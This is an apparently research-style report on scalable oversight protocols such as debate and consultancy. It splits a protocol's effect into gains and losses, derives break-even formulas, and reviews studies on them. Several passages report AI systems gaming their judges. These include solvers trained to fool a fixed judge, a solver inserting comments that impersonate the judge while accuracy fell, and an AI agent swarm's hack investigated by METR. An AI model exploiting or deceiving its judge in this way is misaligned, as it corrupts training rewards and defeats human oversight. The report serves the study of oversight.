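# Splitting an oversight protocol's effect into gains on questions the judge gets wrong alone and losses on questions it gets right alone

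## What does a single accuracy figure leave out?

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that studies how people can check the work of AI systems more capable than themselves. In a typical experiment, researchers give a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, help from stronger AI systems and count how often the judge answers correctly. The help follows a fixed procedure, called an oversight protocol. An adviser is any AI system whose arguments, critique or answer the judge sees under the protocol.

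Researchers usually score a protocol by how much it changes the judge's overall accuracy. That change is the share of questions the judge gets wrong alone but right with the protocol, minus the share the judge gets right alone but wrong with the protocol. Two protocols can therefore change accuracy by the same amount while overturning very different numbers of the judge's correct answers.

### Why weaker judges check stronger systems

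Much of the training of current AI models relies on ratings of their outputs. People give the ratings in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and another model gives them in reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Training then pushes the model towards highly rated outputs, so the raters need to be able to tell a right answer from a convincing wrong one. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that when raters can't, training may produce models that merely sound truthful.

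For the most capable model of its day, the obvious remedy of using a stronger rater may not be available. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, consider it natural for developers to use the previous generation of model to judge the next one in training, which makes the judge weaker from the start. Training also changes which mistakes remain. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when AI systems do safety research, optimisation concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

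The volume of material can also be a problem. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated a hack by a swarm of AI agents. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and about 1.2 million file fragments on a message board. METR's small team used AI to read the material, which cost roughly $400,000, and ended up with doubts about whether the AI's account was true.

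### What goes in and what comes out

In most of the experiments, each item is a question with two candidate answers, one of them correct, and the judge picks one. The protocols differ in what the judge can read before picking.

In direct question answering, the judge reads only the question and the two answers. This is the unassisted baseline, and the answer the judge picks is the unassisted answer.

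Debate adds two advisers, one arguing for each answer. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling one, which would give the debater with the true answer an advantage. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), both debaters write at the same time for three rounds, up to 150 words each per round, and see only what was written in earlier rounds. The judge then reads the transcript and chooses an answer. In the study by Michael and colleagues, the judges were people, and so were most of the debaters. The human debaters, many of them from a university debate team, stood in for future AI systems. The judge could question both sides, gave a probability for each answer at every turn, and decided when to stop.

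In assigned consultancy, the experimenter tells a single adviser which answer to defend, and that answer is correct half the time. The judge can question the adviser before picking an answer. Michael and colleagues introduced this protocol as a worst-case version of RLHF, with one unreliable expert and nobody to contradict it. A judge who always believes the adviser scores 50%.

In open consultancy the adviser picks its own side, so a judge who always agrees matches the adviser's accuracy, which can be quite high. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), the adviser chose the correct answer on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, consider open consultancy the cleaner comparison for debate, because assigned consultancy handicaps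 the adviser by making it defend answers it would not endorse. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) explain in *Confirmation bias* that "open consultancy" originally meant that developers also train the adviser to be as convincing as possible. Most experiments, including theirs, skip the training and only let the adviser choose its side, which is probably an easier test for the judge.

In some newer experiments, the judge evaluates a single solution instead of choosing between a pair of answers. One model writes the solution, a critic comments on it, and the judge decides whether it is correct. Gains and losses are counted the same way, except that the judge's verdict on the solution without the critic's comments replaces the unassisted answer.

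### The record of averages

Debate's early successes came from tests in which the judge knew little about the answer beforehand. Khan and colleagues asked judges about short stories that only the advisers could read. Without help, model judges were right 48% of the time and human judges 60%, where guessing gives 50%. Debate raised these figures to 76% and 88%. Michael and colleagues also hid the stories from the judge, and in 91% of their debates the judge's opening probability was between 45% and 55%. Such a judge has hardly any correct beliefs for an adviser to overturn, so nearly all of a good debate's effect appears as improvement.

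In 2024 Kenton and colleagues carried the comparison to nine tasks of 128 questions each, including mathematics, logic, general knowledge and questions about images. Debate beat assigned consultancy across the tasks. Against direct answering the picture was mixed. On tasks with a hidden text, debate helped every judge except the weakest. On text tasks where judge and advisers had the same information, the result depended on the judge:

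- Gemma 7B, the weakest, did better alone than with debate.
- GPT-3.5 did better with debate (p = 0.037).
- Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no statistically significant difference (p = 0.1).
- Gemini Pro 1.5, which was also the model doing the debating, did worse with debate.

The models are old now, but the results are still puzzling because each comparison is between two averages. When Gemini Pro 1.0 scores about the same with and without debate, debate may have changed almost none of its answers, or it may have corrected many wrong answers and made about as many right ones wrong. The averages fit both explanations equally well, even though the two call for opposite responses from anyone trying to improve the protocol.

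The unassisted baseline was still a real advance. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) explain in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that an experimenter without one can credit debate with answers the judge already knew. But a baseline average gives only the number of those answers, not whether the judge kept them after hearing the advisers. Carro and colleagues therefore record what each judge believes before the debate and count changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong.

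### Four outcomes for one item

Suppose a judge answers the same item twice, once alone and once under the protocol. Each answer can be right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes. An item is called known if the judge answers it correctly alone, and unknown if the judge answers it incorrectly alone. These labels are shorthand, since a lucky guess also counts as correct unless a stricter rule excludes it.

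Take a judge who gets 60 of 100 questions right alone, and two invented protocols, A and B.

| Alone | Under the protocol | Protocol A | Protocol B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 58 | 40 |
| Right | Wrong (a loss) | 2 | 20 |
| Wrong | Right (a gain) | 7 | 25 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 33 | 15 |
| **Right under the protocol** | | **65** | **65** |

Both protocols raise the judge from 60 to 65 correct answers out of 100, so an experimenter who published only accuracy would call them equally good. But B overturned 20 of the 60 answers the judge had right alone, while A overturned only 2. These overturned answers are new errors, and they account for 20 of the 35 errors that remain under B and 2 of the 35 under A.

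B corrected 25 of the 40 answers the judge got wrong alone, and A corrected only 7. If somebody could tell in advance which questions to send through the protocol and which to leave to the judge alone, B could reach 85 correct answers and A at most 67. B is the more promising protocol if that sorting is possible and the more harmful one if it isn't. Someone who saw only the score of 65 would have no reason to ask whether the questions can be sorted this way.

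Researchers in neighbouring fields have found the same problem. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), which is about revising prompts for language models, counts "recovered" and "regressed" examples and calls their total churn. In the example above, A has a churn of 9 and B has a churn of 45.

Real data can look much more like B than like A. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, asked 29 language models to reconsider their own answers. This set-up has no adviser, so it is not an oversight protocol, but each item has the same four outcomes. On 1,319 school-level arithmetic problems, Llama-3.1-8B gained 25.5 percentage points by reconsidering. It corrected 381 wrong answers but spoiled 44 of the 230 it had originally got right, or 19.1%. The larger Llama-3.1-70B lost only 1.1 points on a reading task of 3,270 questions, even though 281 of its answers changed between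 right and wrong, 122 for the better and 159 for the worse.

Zhang also tested the sorting that would make a protocol like B worth using, with a filter that decides from a model's first answer whether to ask for a second. For Qwen2.5-7B, reconsidering every answer on the reading task cut accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, but reconsidering only the answers the filter selected raised it to 86.0%. A procedure that lowers accuracy on average can therefore still make enough good corrections to be useful when applied selectively. Zhang treats the filter results as exploratory, and for some other models the filter lost gains that reconsidering every answer would have kept.

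### Why the losses matter for oversight

A and B both result in 35 errors. This makes them equally good if the judge's answers aren't used for anything further and every mistake does the same harm, but in oversight neither condition usually holds.

The 33 errors that A leaves in place show the limits of the judge and of the help. The 20 losses under B are different because the judge answers those questions correctly alone and incorrectly with the protocol. Leaving out the protocol would have avoided these errors, without a better judge or cleverer advisers. The losses are also evidence that something the advisers write can move this judge away from the truth, unless the judge is inconsistent and would have changed some answers anyway.

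That evidence is worrying because a judge's verdicts become the reward in training, and training reinforces whatever raises that reward. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on arithmetic problems against a fixed judge. In one pairing, the judge accepted 57% of the model's answers to unseen problems at the start and 91% after 150 training steps, while the share that was correct fell from 33% to 25%. One solution that fooled a stronger judge in the same study was right in every step except the last, where it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. These judges had no advisers, so the errors were their own. A protocol that produces losses adds more errors that training can exploit, on questions the judge would have gotten right alone.

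A 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues provides evidence that a critic can both help and harm a judge's accuracy. They trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge, including by inserting comments that impersonated it, and accuracy fell while reward kept rising. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed informative for much longer, and the solver's accuracy peaked about two points higher. This worked only after the researchers limited the length of the critic's output. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote more and more and soon won on almost all problems. The solver was getting well over half of them right, so the judge must have been rejecting many correct solutions, probably including many that it would have accepted without a critic.

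When verdicts serve as rewards, the kind of error behind a loss also matters. Elasky and colleagues note that accepting a wrong solution rewards the model for flawed reasoning, whereas rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward. Debate helped in three of their five model pairings. In those three, the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted was 7 to 10 percentage points lower than under open consultancy, while the share of correct solutions it rejected stayed roughly flat. By their reasoning, a protocol that leads a judge to accept wrong solutions it would have rejected alone does more damage in training than one that leads it to reject correct ones it would have accepted, even if both cause the same number of losses.

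## How does the net change divide into gains and losses?

Write a for the judge's unassisted accuracy, which is 0.60 in the example of protocols A and B, and b for the assisted accuracy, the share of all items the judge answers correctly under the protocol, which is 0.65 for both. The net change is b − a. Two rates describe what each protocol did to get there:

- The loss rate, l, is the share of known items that the judge answers wrongly under the protocol. It is 2 out of 60 (3.3%) for A and 20 out of 60 (33.3%) for B.
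- The gain rate, g, is the share of unknown items that the judge answers correctly under the protocol. It is 7 out of 40 (17.5%) for A and 25 out of 40 (62.5%) for B.

### From four outcomes to one equation

The judge's correct answers under a protocol come from two places. Some are known items that the judge still gets right. Known items make up a share a of the total and the judge keeps a fraction 1 − l of them, so they contribute a(1 − l). The others are unknown items that the judge now gets right, and they contribute (1 − a)g. Together they give the assisted accuracy:

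b = a(1 − l) + (1 − a)g

Subtracting a from both sides gives the net change:

b − a = (1 − a)g − a·l

The gain share, (1 − a)g, and the loss share, a·l, are gains and losses as shares of all items. The net change is 0.07 − 0.02 = 0.05 for A and 0.25 − 0.20 = 0.05 for B.

This equation holds exactly, however the judge behaves, for any set of questions the judge answers both alone and under the protocol, provided every answer is either right or wrong. Researchers studying self-correction, in which models reconsider their own answers, have derived the same equation several times. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, wrote it as a weighted average like the first line above. Zhang used the second form to explain why reconsidering so often hurts models that already do well.

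### Rates and shares

The 19.1% figure for Llama-3.1-8B in Zhang's arithmetic test is a loss rate (44 losses out of 230 known items), which measures how easily the model abandons a right answer. The same 44 losses are 3.3% of all 1,319 problems, and this share measures how many errors the procedure adds overall.

A reader who mistook the 19.1% loss rate for a share would think that reconsidering had turned about 250 right answers wrong. Mistaking the 3.3% share for a rate would suggest that the model almost never abandons a right answer, when it does so nearly one time in five. Subtracting the loss rate from the gain rate also gives the wrong net change, 15.9 points instead of 25.5.

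Comparing this model with the larger Llama-3.1-70B on Zhang's reading task shows how much the conversion matters. The accuracies and shares in the table are this report's calculations from Zhang's counts.

| | Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | Llama-3.1-70B, reading |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before reconsidering | 17.4% | 89.3% |
| Gain rate | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Loss rate | 19.1% | 5.4% |
| Gain share | 28.9% | 3.7% |
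| Loss share | 3.3% | 4.9% |
| Net change (points) | +25.5 | −1.1 |

The larger model has the same gain rate as the smaller one and less than a third of its loss rate, so on rates alone it looks better at reconsidering. Its accuracy still fell, because it started with 2,921 right answers and only 349 wrong ones.

### Break-even accuracy

Gains and losses cancel when (1 − a)g = a·l. Solving for a gives the break-even accuracy:

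a = g / (g + l)

A protocol helps on average if the judge's accuracy alone is below the break-even level, which is 84% for protocol A and 65% for protocol B, and hurts if it is above. B helps a judge who gets 60% of questions right alone, but it would hurt one who gets 70% right if its rates of gain and loss stayed the same.

The protocol raises accuracy only if the gain rate g is more than a / (1 − a) times the loss rate l, where a is the judge's accuracy alone. For a judge who is right half the time, g only has to be larger than l. At 80% accuracy g has to be more than four times l, and at 90% more than nine times.

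Yang and colleagues asked eleven models each question a second time. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, GPT-4 Turbo corrected 49.6% of its wrong answers and changed only 11.6% of its right answers to wrong ones, but its accuracy fell from 84.3% to 82.3%. At those rates, gains and losses balance when the initial accuracy is 81% (own calculation), and GPT-4 Turbo started above that.

The same thing can happen when models talk to each other. In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, Li, Liu and Yuen (2026) had three copies of a model answer a question, discuss it for three rounds and then vote. This kind of debate has no separate judge, so the majority answer before discussion stands in for the unassisted answer. In one run of 200 questions with the model GLM-4.6, discussion corrected 5 of 48 wrong majorities and overturned 6 of 152 right ones. The gain rate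 was more than twice the loss rate, but accuracy still fell from 76.0% to 75.5%.

*When Self-Verification Hurts* (2026) uses the threshold to decide when to repair a model's answers to financial questions. Each item is a separate fact that a complete answer must state correctly. If repair recovers a fraction f of the missed facts and damages a fraction d of the correct ones, it is worthwhile once the fraction missed reaches d / (f + d), which is one minus the break-even accuracy. To estimate f and d, the method first repairs every draft in a calibration set, including the good ones. An experimenter who ran a protocol only on doubtful items would learn very little about its losses.

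The expression g / (g + l) is also the accuracy a model converges to if it keeps reconsidering its answers with the same two rates every round, as Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*. Each round raises accuracy if it is below this value and lowers it if it is above. The predicted curves closely fit five rounds of real self-correction, and changing the starting accuracy did not change the final accuracy.

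If that carried over to oversight, repeating B would be pointless, since the judge reaches 65% after one round and could never get much further. Repeating A would slowly lift the judge towards 84%. This is probably too optimistic for A, because it is likely to fail again on the items it didn't fix the first time.

### The ceiling

Suppose the judge kept every known item and still made all of its gains. Setting l to zero in the first equation gives the ceiling:

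a + (1 − a)g

With perfect sorting, the ceiling is 67 correct answers for A and 85 for B. The ceiling minus the assisted accuracy always equals the loss share. For GPT-4 Turbo on MMLU, the ceiling is 92.1% (own calculation), nearly eight points above the accuracy of the model's first answers, even though reconsidering every answer lowered its accuracy by two points.

Real sorting falls somewhere in between, and *The Calibration Floor* (2026) gives an equation for it. A filter sends an item for revision when the model's confidence is below some threshold. Let T be the share of unknown items the filter sends and F the share of known items it sends. The net change becomes

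(1 − a)·T·g − a·F·l

where g and l are now the rates among the items sent. A perfect filter has T = 1 and F = 0, which gives the ceiling. With no filter both are 1, which gives back the original equation.

How close anyone can get to the ceiling depends on whether losses can be prevented without preventing gains, and the evidence is discouraging. Li and colleagues replayed 6,925 saved debates under a rule that always kept the majority from before the discussion. The rule prevented 251 losses but also 804 gains. They then trained a filter to keep the earlier majority only when a loss looked likely, but when they tuned it for the best overall result on some models and tested it on others, it never intervened. On a separate set of debates with more losses, simple filters based on the first round of discussion improved the overall result, but only by 17 and 18 debates.

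Changing the instructions also trades gains against losses. When Yang and colleagues told Llama3-8B to trust its answers, it lost fewer right answers but corrected fewer wrong ones. When they told it to look for errors, it corrected more wrong answers but lost more right ones. They reduced losses and increased gains together only when they trained the model on examples of keeping right answers and correcting wrong ones.

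### Why rankings reverse

P and Q are two more invented protocols. P has a gain rate of 0.5 and a loss rate of 0.2. Q has a lower gain rate, 0.3, but also a lower loss rate, 0.05.

| Unassisted accuracy | Net change, P | Net change, Q | Ceiling, P | Ceiling, Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | +22 | +16 | 70% | 58% |
| 57% | +10 | +10 | 79% | 70% |
| 80% | −6 | +2 | 90% | 86% |

An experimenter who tests P and Q on a task where the judge alone gets 40% of questions right will recommend P, while one who uses a task where the judge alone gets 80% right will recommend Q and report that P does harm. Neither has made a mistake, because each protocol's gain and loss rates are the same in both experiments and the recommendations differ only because the judge's accuracy does.

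The net change can be written as g − a(g + l), a straight line that falls from g when the judge alone gets every question wrong (a = 0) to −l when it gets every question right (a = 1). P's line starts higher and falls twice as steeply as the other protocol's. The lines cross where P's extra gains equal its extra losses, at a = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.15), or about 0.57. They can cross only if the protocol with the higher gain rate also has the higher loss rate. If one protocol is better on both rates, it has the higher net change at every level of accuracy.

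The two instructions that Yang and colleagues gave to Llama3-8B are an example of such a pair. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the instruction to look for errors had a gain rate of 62.3% and a loss rate of 45.4%, while the instruction to be confident had rates of 8.9% and 3.9%. Since the model's initial accuracy was 62.3%, looking for errors lowered accuracy by 4.8 points and being confident raised it by 0.9. With the same rates but an initial accuracy below 56%, looking for errors would have been the better instruction. The net changes and the 56% threshold are our own calculations from the published rates.

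P always has the higher ceiling, which matters if a filter is available. For the judge who gets 80% right, suppose a filter sends 90% of the unknown items and 30% of the known ones through the protocol. If the gain and loss rates among the items sent are unchanged, P gains 4.2 points instead of losing 6, and Q also gains 4.2. The two protocols tie for this judge whenever the filter sends unknown items at three times the rate of known ones. A higher ratio would favour P and a lower one Q. The choice between them therefore depends on the judge's accuracy and on how well somebody can tell the judge's good answers from its bad ones, as well as on the gain and loss rates.

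### When the rates themselves move

The lines for P and Q are straight only because g and l stay fixed while a changes. In a real experiment, a changes because the task is easier or the judge is better, and either is likely to change g and l as well. A stronger judge can answer without help the easier items that a weaker judge doesn't know. The remaining unknown items are harder, so g may fall. The stronger judge may also abandon its right answers less often, which would lower l.

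Extrapolating from MMLU to school arithmetic gives a poor prediction for GPT-4 Turbo. The model starts at 93.6% on arithmetic, and applying its MMLU rates to that figure predicts a drop of 7.7 points (own calculation). The actual drop was 1.5 points, because the model changed only 3.2% of its right answers to wrong ones on arithmetic, compared with 11.6% on MMLU. It also corrected a smaller share of its wrong answers, 23.9% compared with 49.6%.

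Loss rates differ just as much between models on the same task. In the debates that Li and colleagues ran on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the average loss rate was 0% for the DeepSeek family of models and 25% for the Qwen family. Within the Qwen family, loss rates ranged from 5% to 48%. A general willingness to change answers doesn't explain these differences, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3.1-8B revised their answers about equally often but had loss rates of 2.2% and 8.5%, respectively.

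A protocol's effect also depends on the adviser, including how often it is right. Elasky and colleagues found that debate beat open consultancy only where the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and where the judge checked the critic's claims instead of merely summarising them. The judge's own problem-solving ability did not predict which pairings would benefit. They treat this pattern as a hypothesis because they tested so few pairings. If it is right, the judge's unassisted accuracy a is not enough to predict a protocol's effect, because two judges with the same a can respond very differently to the same critic.

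The break-even accuracy is most reliable for the judge, task and set of advisers it was calculated for. If only the mix of items changes, for instance because an experimenter drops half the known items at random, g and l stay the same apart from sampling error, and the formula gives the right answer. For a new judge or task, the break-even accuracy is at best a first guess.

### The same split under other names

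Other fields have been counting these flips for years, but under inconsistent names. Zhang calls them recovery and harm, while Li and colleagues call them correction and collapse. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) uses the two words in its title, and notes that Liu and Meng independently defined the same two quantities as an "error correction rate" and an "error introduction rate".

Three groups of metrics need care because they have similar names for different fractions, which is more likely to mislead readers than different names for the same fraction. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, compared an image classifier with the newer model that replaces it. Yang and colleagues compared a model's first and second answers. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, had people answer a question, see an AI system's advice and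 answer again.

| Metric | Counted | Divided by | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative flip rate (Yan and colleagues) | Old model right, new model wrong | All items | a·l, the loss share |
| Relative negative flip rate (Yan and colleagues) | The negative flip rate | Old model's accuracy × new model's error rate | l / (1 − b) |
| Confidence level (Yang and colleagues) | Right before, right after | Items right before | 1 − l |
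| Critique score (Yang and colleagues) | Wrong before, right after | Items wrong before | g |
| Relative AI reliance (Schemmer and colleagues) | Person wrong, adviser right, final answer right | Items with person wrong and adviser right | g, only where the adviser is right |
| Relative self-reliance (Schemmer and colleagues) | Person right, adviser wrong, final answer right | Items with person right and adviser wrong | 1 − l, only where the adviser is wrong |

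The negative flip rate is a share of all cases, despite its name. Yan and colleagues give the example of two image classifiers that differ only in their random starting values. Both are 78.3% accurate, but they disagree on 10.4% of images. If half of those disagreements are flips from right to wrong, the negative flip rate is 5.2%. Dividing that by the 78.3% of images the first model gets right gives a loss rate of 6.6% (own calculation). Neither model is better, so flips alone don't prove that a change did damage.

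The relative version compares the flips with the number that would occur if the two models made their mistakes independently. When Yan and colleagues trained a smaller classifier twice, 6.44% of images flipped from right to wrong, about 30% of the rate expected under independence. They then trained the second model to imitate the first, with extra weight on the images the first had got right. Negative flips fell to 2.35% and accuracy barely changed. The equation for the net change implies that the gain share also fell, from 6.4% to 2.1% (own calculation), so the new model mostly changed fewer answers in either direction. Reporting losses without the matching gains can therefore mislead as much as reporting only the net change.

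Yang and colleagues also offer a combined score for comparing self-correction between models with different starting accuracies. It uses only the accuracy before and after, so protocols A and B would both score 0.60, even though the other two metrics distinguish them.

The reliance measures of Schemmer and colleagues are the easiest to misread, because they leave out every item on which the person and the adviser initially agree. If the person's initial answer, the adviser's answer and the person's final answer are all the same, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the adviser or on their own judgement. If the person ends up rejecting an answer that both had given, "reliance" is a doubtful description.

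These reasons make sense if the aim is to study reliance, but following them changes the denominator a lot. Suppose a judge alone gets 60 of 100 two-answer items right. The adviser disagrees with the judge on 10 of those 60 items and on 20 of the other 40, and the judge gives up 5 right answers. Relative self-reliance is 50% (5 of 10), but the loss rate is 8.3% (5 of 60) and the loss share is 5% (5 of 100). *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) lists another measure, "over-reliance", which divides the same 5 losses by all 30 disagreements and gives 17%. Of the 22 experiments it reviews, 10 used relative AI reliance, 9 used relative self-reliance and 13 used some measure of over-reliance.

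Even more items drop out when there are more than two possible answers. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked people to tell colds, influenza and dengue fever apart with an AI system's help. If the patient has a cold but the person suspects influenza and the AI suggests dengue, the two disagree, yet the case counts towards neither measure. It is still an unknown item, so it belongs in the denominator of the gain rate.

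Relative self-reliance and relative AI reliance can be applied to consultancy but not to a two-sided debate, where the judge initially agrees with one adviser and disagrees with the other on every item. Gain and loss rates work in both settings because they depend only on the judge's answer alone, the judge's answer under the protocol, and the correct answer.

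## When does a judge count as knowing an answer?

In the examples so far, an item counted as known if the judge answered it correctly once without help. This rule needs only one answer per question and matches how most experiments collect their baseline. But a judge who guessed by coin toss would count as knowing about half of any set of two-option questions, and the set of known questions would change if the judge answered again. Researchers can set a stricter rule by asking the judge several times, using the judge's confidence, or consulting a panel. The choice of rule determines which items can be lost and which can be gained, so the same answers can produce very different loss rates.

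### Lucky guesses

Suppose a judge truly knows a share k of a set of two-option questions and guesses at random on the rest. Half the guesses come out right, so the judge's unassisted accuracy is

a = k + (1 − k)/2

which gives k = 2a − 1. A judge who is right 60% of the time truly knows only 20% of the answers. Out of 100 questions, this judge knows 20 and guesses on 80, and 40 of the guesses are right. Two thirds of the 60 correct answers are therefore luck.

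If the judge answers the same questions again with no help, guessing afresh on the 80, about 20 of the 40 lucky guesses come out wrong and about 20 of the 40 unlucky ones come out right. An experimenter would record a loss rate of one third (20 of 60), a gain rate of one half (20 of 40) and no net change. In general, fresh guessing produces a gain rate of 1/2 and a loss rate of (1 − a)/(2a).

| Unassisted accuracy | Truly known | Correct answers that are luck | Loss rate from fresh guessing |
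|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 67% | 33% |
| 70% | 40% | 43% | 21% |
| 80% | 60% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 80% | 11% | 5.6% |

Protocol B, the hypothetical protocol that overturned 20 of a judge's 60 correct answers, has the same loss rate as the first row. If that judge was guessing on 80 of the 100 questions, B may not have overturned any answer the judge knew.

The formula assumes that the judge either knows the answer or guesses, but judges also hold false beliefs. If the judge holds false beliefs about a share m of the questions, the share it knows rises to 2a − 1 + m. On 100 questions, a judge with 60% accuracy could be sure and right about 60 and sure and wrong about 40, without guessing on any. So 2a − 1 is the smallest share the judge can know, and an experimenter can't work out from accuracy alone how much more it knows.

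With n options instead of two, k = (na − 1)/(n − 1). This matters in *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (Zhang, Qomi and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on 200 four-option questions about water chemistry, with and without help from a simulation program rather than an adviser. The models scored between 27% and 42% alone, close to guessing.

If the models guessed whenever they didn't know, their lucky guesses should be no easier for the simulator than the questions they got wrong. The simulator should then get the same fraction of both groups wrong, which gives an expected number of losses from luck. The estimates in the table are this report's calculations.

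| | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right alone | 84 | 78 | 55 |
| Estimated lucky guesses among them | 39 | 41 | 48 |
| Gain rate with the simulator | 84% | 51% | 53% |
| Losses expected from luck | 6 | 20 | 23 |
| Actual losses | 14 | 32 | 24 |

GPT-5.2 had the highest loss rate, 44%, and Zhang and colleagues call it the least stable of their models, but luck would explain nearly all its losses. GPT-5.1 had a slightly lower loss rate, 41%, but lost about 12 more answers than expected from luck. The numbers are small and the correction for luck is rough, partly because the models didn't guess evenly across the options. GPT-5.4, for example, favoured B, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured C. Still, a ranking of models by raw loss rate may mostly reflect how much each one guessed.

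### Asking more than once

Repeating the question separates knowledge from luck more directly. The best-known scheme comes from Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*. They wanted to know what happens when developers train a language model on facts it doesn't already know, so they had to sort facts by how well the model knew them. They put each question to Google's PaLM 2-S model with ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt. For each set they collected one "greedy" answer, built from the model's most probable next word at every step, and 16 answers with some randomness. These 170 answers put a question into one of four grades:

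- **HighlyKnown** (24% of questions): all ten greedy answers are right.
- **MaybeKnown** (23%): some of the greedy answers are right, but not all.
- **WeaklyKnown** (17%): no greedy answer is right, but at least one of the random ones is.
- **Unknown** (36%): none of the 170 answers is right.

Nobody has a list of what a model really knows, so the researchers checked whether the grades predicted later behaviour. After further training on other questions, the model answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly. When the researchers stopped that training early, it answered at least 95% of the HighlyKnown ones correctly. Using fewer than ten prompts made the Unknown grade less reliable, because the model could answer more of the questions graded Unknown.

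Later researchers kept the idea but changed the cut-offs. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) take six answers per question and study only the questions where all six are right or none are. *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (2025) uses ten answers and a threshold of seven. *When to Trust Context* (2025), which proposes a form of debate for deciding whether to believe a supplied text, keeps four grades but bases them on the percentage of right answers out of 32. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) require a model to do well on four versions of each question, two of which ask for the fact in reverse.

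| Scheme | Answers per question | Known (or top grade) | In between | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gekhman and colleagues | 170 | All 10 greedy answers right | At least one answer right | None right |
| Simhi and colleagues | 6 | All right | 1 to 5 right | None right |
| *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* | 10 | At least 7 right | 4 to 6 right | At most 3 right |
| *When to Trust Context* | 32 | At least 85% right | Some right, under 85% | None right |
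| Calderon and colleagues | 8 for each of 4 versions | Over half right on every version | No such grade | All other questions |

A fact that a model gets right 80% of the time would usually count as known under the seven-out-of-ten threshold. *When to Trust Context* would usually place it between known and unknown, and Simhi and colleagues would usually have excluded it.

All these schemes grade answers to open questions, where a lucky guess is rare. They need stricter cut-offs when the judge chooses between two answers, because a judge who guesses will be right at least seven times out of ten on 17% of questions. For the judge who knows 20 answers and guesses on 80, about 14 guessed questions would pass that cut-off and make up 41% of the "known" items. If the cut-off were ten out of ten, fewer than one in a thousand guessed questions would pass. The bottom grade also means something different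 with two options. A guesser is almost never wrong ten times in a row, so a judge who is wrong every time probably holds a false belief.

A judge can answer a question correctly on every run without knowing the answer. A model that always picks option B when it doesn't know the answer will be consistent across runs, and it will be right on half of two-option questions. Changing the order of the options between runs exposes this habit. In their multiple-choice tests, Calderon and colleagues shuffled the options so that each of the four positions held the correct answer in exactly two of the eight runs.

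A consistent answer can also be fragile. Simhi and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six and changed the prompt. The models then got 3% to 14% of those questions wrong. Some of the new prompts were harmless, such as an instruction to be accurate. Llama-3.1-8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when told to be truthful. Similarly, *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study by researchers at Meta, found that Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent of nine judges when nobody challenged it, changing only 2% of its verdicts, but changed 44% under sustained pressure.

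### Confidence and hidden knowledge

An experimenter can't ask a person the same question 170 times, because the person will remember the previous answer. Experimenters usually ask for a probability or a confidence rating instead, which helps with borderline cases. If a judge gives the right answer a probability of 51% before a debate and 49% afterwards, the single-answer rule counts this as a loss, although the judge's confidence hardly changed. A rule that requires the judge to give the right answer at least 80% would never have counted the question as known.

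Confidence ratings are only as reliable as the judge's estimate of its own accuracy, and *Jagged Judges* reports that language models tend to overstate their confidence. Researchers can instead use the probability a model assigns to the words of its verdict, but many companies no longer reveal these probabilities for their most capable models. The probabilities are also harder to use when a model reasons at length before giving its verdict.

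Gekhman and colleagues compared their method of asking a question repeatedly with one that uses the probability a model assigns to an answer being true. When both methods labelled the same share of questions unknown, the model later answered many more of the probability method's "unknown" questions correctly than of those labelled unknown by repeated questioning. They describe this comparison as preliminary, and it covers one model.

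A model may also contain knowledge that none of its answers reveal. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) pairs right answers with wrong ones and defines knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher. The score can come from the model's output probabilities or from a simple classifier trained on its internal activity. Across three models, knowledge measured with the classifier was on average 40% higher than knowledge measured with output probabilities. On 9% of questions, the classifier ranked the right answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

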